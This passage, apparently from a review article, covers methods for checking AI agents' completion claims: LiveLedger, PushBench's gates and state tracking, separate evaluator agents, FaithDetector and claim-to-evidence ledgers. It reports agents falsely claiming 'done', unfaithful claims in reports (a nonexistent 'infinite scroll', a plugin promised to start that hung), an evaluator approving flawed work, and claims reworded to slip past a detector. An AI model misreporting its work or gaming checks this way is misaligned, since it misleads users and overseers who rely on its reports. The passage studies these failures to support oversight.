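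The researchers also compared completed checklists with actual success, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the subgoals in runs by an agent built on a smaller model, Gemma 3. When the checker marked every subgoal complete, the agent had accomplished the task 79% of the time. Only 60% of successful runs had every subgoal marked complete, partly because agents sometimes found a different route. The share of subgoals marked complete was more informative, ranking a random successful run above a random failed one 84% of the time. Because one model checked another's work, these figures provide little evidence of how accurately a model marks its own.

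### LiveLedger

The Epistemic Ledger records what a search agent's evidence supports and what the agent believes. In LiveLedger, Ko and colleagues' live version, a language model updates the evidence entries after each search, and the agent sees them before it decides what to do next. LiveLedger leaves out the agent's beliefs because the update comes before the agent has reasoned about the new results.

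| Agent | Correct answers, without and with LiveLedger | Underverified answers, without and with LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |

The largest improvements, listed as 11.6% and 26.5% in the paper's summary, are percentage-point changes. In relative terms, the larger ReAct agent gave about 30% more correct answers and 35% fewer underverified ones with LiveLedger. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent without LiveLedger, improved much less.

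LiveLedger isn't a verifier. In the ReAct agents, the model that searches also keeps the ledger. Tongyi DeepResearch couldn't update the ledger reliably after its specialised training, so the researchers used a separate model, gpt-oss-20b, to do it.

A much simpler method achieved most of the reduction in underverified answers. Whenever the larger ReAct agent was about to answer, the researchers inserted a one-sentence reminder to check whether it had verified all the constraints, up to three times per question. The underverified rate fell to 52.9%, close to LiveLedger's 49.8%. But accuracy rose only to 41.3%, and runs averaged about 27 more turns, while LiveLedger shortened them. The reminder mostly helped the agent confirm answers that were already correct. With LiveLedger, the agent also considered more candidates per turn.

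Accuracy is also a more trustworthy measure here than underverified answers. gpt-oss-120b both identifies underverified answers and keeps the ledger for the larger ReAct agent, so its judgments and the ledger may share mistakes. GPT-5 judged accuracy against an answer key.

The smaller ReAct agent had mixed results. It stopped without considering a requirement less often (45% of questions, down from 55%), but it got stuck in unproductive searches more often (42%, up from 34%) and made more assertions without evidence. A ledger seems to help most when the model is good enough to fill it in and act on it.

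### Verified progress in PushBench

PushBench, the source of the normalised count-error formula, tests whether agents keep working until a verifier has accepted a target number of items. Cai and colleagues kept the individual items fairly easy, so that failures would mostly reflect lost track of progress instead of a lack of skill. The benchmark has two main families of tasks:

- **Retrieval:** The agent searches copies of three open-source Python projects and submits the identifiers of items that match a description. There are 36 tasks with targets of 10, 25, 50 or 100 items, and the agent has 30 to 180 steps, depending on the target.
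- **Work units:** The agent works through a backlog of small jobs, such as checking the columns of a data file or repairing a file's metadata. There are 24 backlogs with targets of 3, 5, 10 or 20 jobs, and the agent has 30 to 160 steps.

The verifier counts each valid item once, however often the agent submits it. Between the model and the task is a controller, which comes in three versions:

- The standard controller carries out the model's actions and lets it stop at any time.
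- The gated controller blocks any attempt to stop before the verified count reaches the target.
- The state-tracking controller also blocks early stops, and it keeps a record of progress. In retrieval tasks, it removes items that the agent has already submitted and replaces a repeated search with the next unseen page of results. In work-unit tasks, where the method is called backlog tracking, it records which jobs are pending, attempted or passed, steers the agent back to the first unfinished one, and prompts it to run the check after an edit.

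Cai and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses. They also tested two systems that give the agent a written memory but no gate. Each range in the table covers results from either the two harnesses or the two memory systems.

| Task and model | Standard | Gated | State or backlog tracking | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, gpt-4.1-mini | 3–8% | 3–8% | 72% | 0–6% |
| Retrieval, gpt-4.1 | 31% | 33–39% | 72% | 44–47% |
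| Retrieval, gpt-5.4 | 17–31% | 22–47% | 69–78% | 72% |
| Work units, gpt-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 4–21% |
| Work units, gpt-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 29% | 8–50% |
| Work units, gpt-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 42–46% |

The gate helped somewhat with retrieval. For gpt-4.1 in one harness, it raised success by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 22.2), while state tracking raised it by 41.7 points (27.8 to 58.3). Without tracking, agents wasted many steps repeating themselves. Almost nine in ten of gpt-4.1-mini's submissions were duplicates under both the standard and the gated controller, and state tracking eliminated the duplicates.

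In a separate test with gpt-4.1, however, a controller that only filtered duplicates did no better than the gate. One that only tracked search pages succeeded 44.4% of the time, and adding the filter to it made no difference. Success rose to 72.2% only when the controller also kept a buffer of documents the agent had already seen and used it to make submissions. Some of the improvement therefore came from the controller doing part of the agent's work, which may be why the weakest model did about as well as the strongest.

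On work units, no run with the gate reached the target, because false completion claims weren't the problem to begin with: none of the 144 runs under the standard controller ended in one. Agents either stopped early in some other way or ran out of steps, often inspecting the same material repeatedly without submitting anything. With the gate, all 144 runs continued until the steps ran out. The extra time let gpt-4.1 finish about 2.5 jobs per backlog instead of 1, but it never reached the target. With backlog tracking, the models averaged between 6.5 and 8 jobs.

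The zeros are also partly due to the simple harnesses. On a third set of tasks, which required small code repairs, both harnesses again completed no tasks with the standard or gated controller, but completed 37.5–41.7% with backlog tracking. Aider, an established coding agent, completed 91.7% with or without backlog tracking. With gpt-5.4, memory alone matched state tracking on retrieval and beat backlog tracking on work units. Stronger agents may therefore need less help from the controller.

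Commercial coding agents still had trouble with large targets. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with gpt-5.4) each completed seven of nine retrieval tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine with a target of 100. Both could ask the verifier for the current count at any time and were told to continue until it reached the target. Cai and colleagues then told them to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates, searched pages and the number remaining. Neither agent completed more tasks with the checklist than without it. At the 100-item target, Claude Code submitted about 13 more duplicates per task with the checklist, and Codex about 9 fewer.

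Each of these results covers only nine tasks, and both products have newer models now. Two agents with two prompts all completed exactly three of the nine tasks at 100 items, so the limit may be partly due to the tasks. Still, the comparison is a useful warning that asking an agent to track its progress isn't the same as tracking it in software.

### What a gate does to the agent's report

A gate intercepts the model's stop signal and lets the run end only if the verifier's checks pass. If the verifier and its checklist are right, the agent's final claim of completion is true, but the agent may be no better at judging its own work.

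Suppose the password reset agent says "done" when it has met seven of the ten requirements. The gate runs the ten tests and returns the three failures. The agent fixes two and says "done" again, the gate returns the remaining failure, and the agent fixes it and says "done" a third time. The user sees only the last claim, which is true, but the log contains all three, including the two false ones. An evaluator who scores only the last report would give the agent full marks, even though its first report had a Brier score of 0.30 if "done" is read as certainty that all ten requirements were met. To measure the agent's own accuracy, the evaluator has to score each claim before the gate responds.

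The gate may even encourage early claims. If there is no penalty for a blocked claim, saying "done" is an easy way for the agent to run the tests. An agent that learned this habit with a gate could mislead users when there isn't one, though PushBench didn't test that.

PushBench's gate also blocks honest reports. It intercepts every attempt to stop below the target, even when the agent stops to ask the user for help. This makes sense in a benchmark whose targets are meant to be achievable, but in real work a requirement may be impossible or need a decision from the user. A gate for real work should block only the claim that everything is done, and let the run end with a report that covers each requirement and lists what is missing.

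Errors in the checklist do more harm once a gate enforces it. In the subgoal experiment by Wang and colleagues, a gate requiring every subgoal would have held back 40% of the successful runs, and 21% of the runs it let through would have failed. A gate also cannot enforce requirements missing from the list, such as those that agents in SWE-CoWork never learned about.

### When no program can check the work

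PushBench's gate and state tracking need a verifier that responds during the run. For requirements that no program can test, such as whether a design is easy to use, developers can use a judge instead. A page on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one context produces the work, a separate one compares it with a goal or rubric, and the loop continues until the check is complete.

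Anthropic described a detailed version of this kind of check in a 2026 follow-up to its harness post. Before the building agent writes any code for a feature, it and an evaluator agent agree on what will count as done. The evaluator then clicks through the running application and grades it against several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the building agent gets the work back with a list of faults. For one part of a program for making video games, the agreement had 27 criteria.

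At first, the evaluator found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway, and it rarely tested unusual cases. The developer read the evaluator's logs and revised its instructions over several rounds until its grades seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed some bugs. Anthropic found that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

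In a comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent produced a game maker whose games didn't respond to the player's input. A system that added a planning agent and an evaluator produced one whose games were playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This was one pair of runs, and it doesn't separate the evaluator's effect from the planning agent's. Anthropic gives no error rate for the evaluator. With Opus 4.6, the developer moved the evaluation to the end of the run and found it unnecessary for tasks the model already handled reliably.

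FaithDetector, the tool by Yang and colleagues, instead checks the report against the transcript. It picks out each checkable claim, looks for the relevant records and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The table gives fuller error rates for FaithDetector and for the one-line request to GPT-6 Astra, based on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The last two rows are approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

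| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 63 | about 195 |
| False alarms | about 42 | about 78 |

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the error, but the one-line request missed it. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm about a file that an installation command normally creates, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed.

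With these error rates, the tool can help guide a reviewer but would cause problems as an automatic gate. Reports averaged about six claims. If false alarms are independent, a gate that blocked any report with an alarm would block about 13% of fully accurate six-claim reports. If an agent could reword a blocked claim and try again, its chance of getting an unfaithful claim through would rise from 13% on one attempt to 34% over three independent attempts. Yang and colleagues recommend using the tool to support human review, not replace it.

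Checking would be easier if reports came with their evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that each completion claim name the version of the work it refers to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. A table of such entries is a claim-to-evidence ledger. For two of the password reset requirements, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions | Not yet checked |
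|---|---|---|---|
| The reset link expires after one hour | Output of a test that opens a link after 61 minutes | Current version, simulated clock | A link from a real e-mail |
| The reset link works only once | Code that marks a link as used | Current version, code read but not run | Opening the same link twice |

The second entry shows that nobody has tested the claim, which a tick would have hidden. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin still hung. Their suggested rewrite of the agent's message reports that the isolated test passed in 19 milliseconds and that starting the plugin in the real program still needs to be checked.

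The ledger is a design proposal, and Yang and colleagues haven't measured its error rate or its effect on readers' decisions. An agent could still cite a record that doesn't support its claim, so someone would have to check the entries. FaithDetector could do some of that checking, but it examines only the claims in a report and doesn't flag requirements the report omits. If the ledger starts with a blank row for each of the user's requirements, a missing claim shows up as an empty row.
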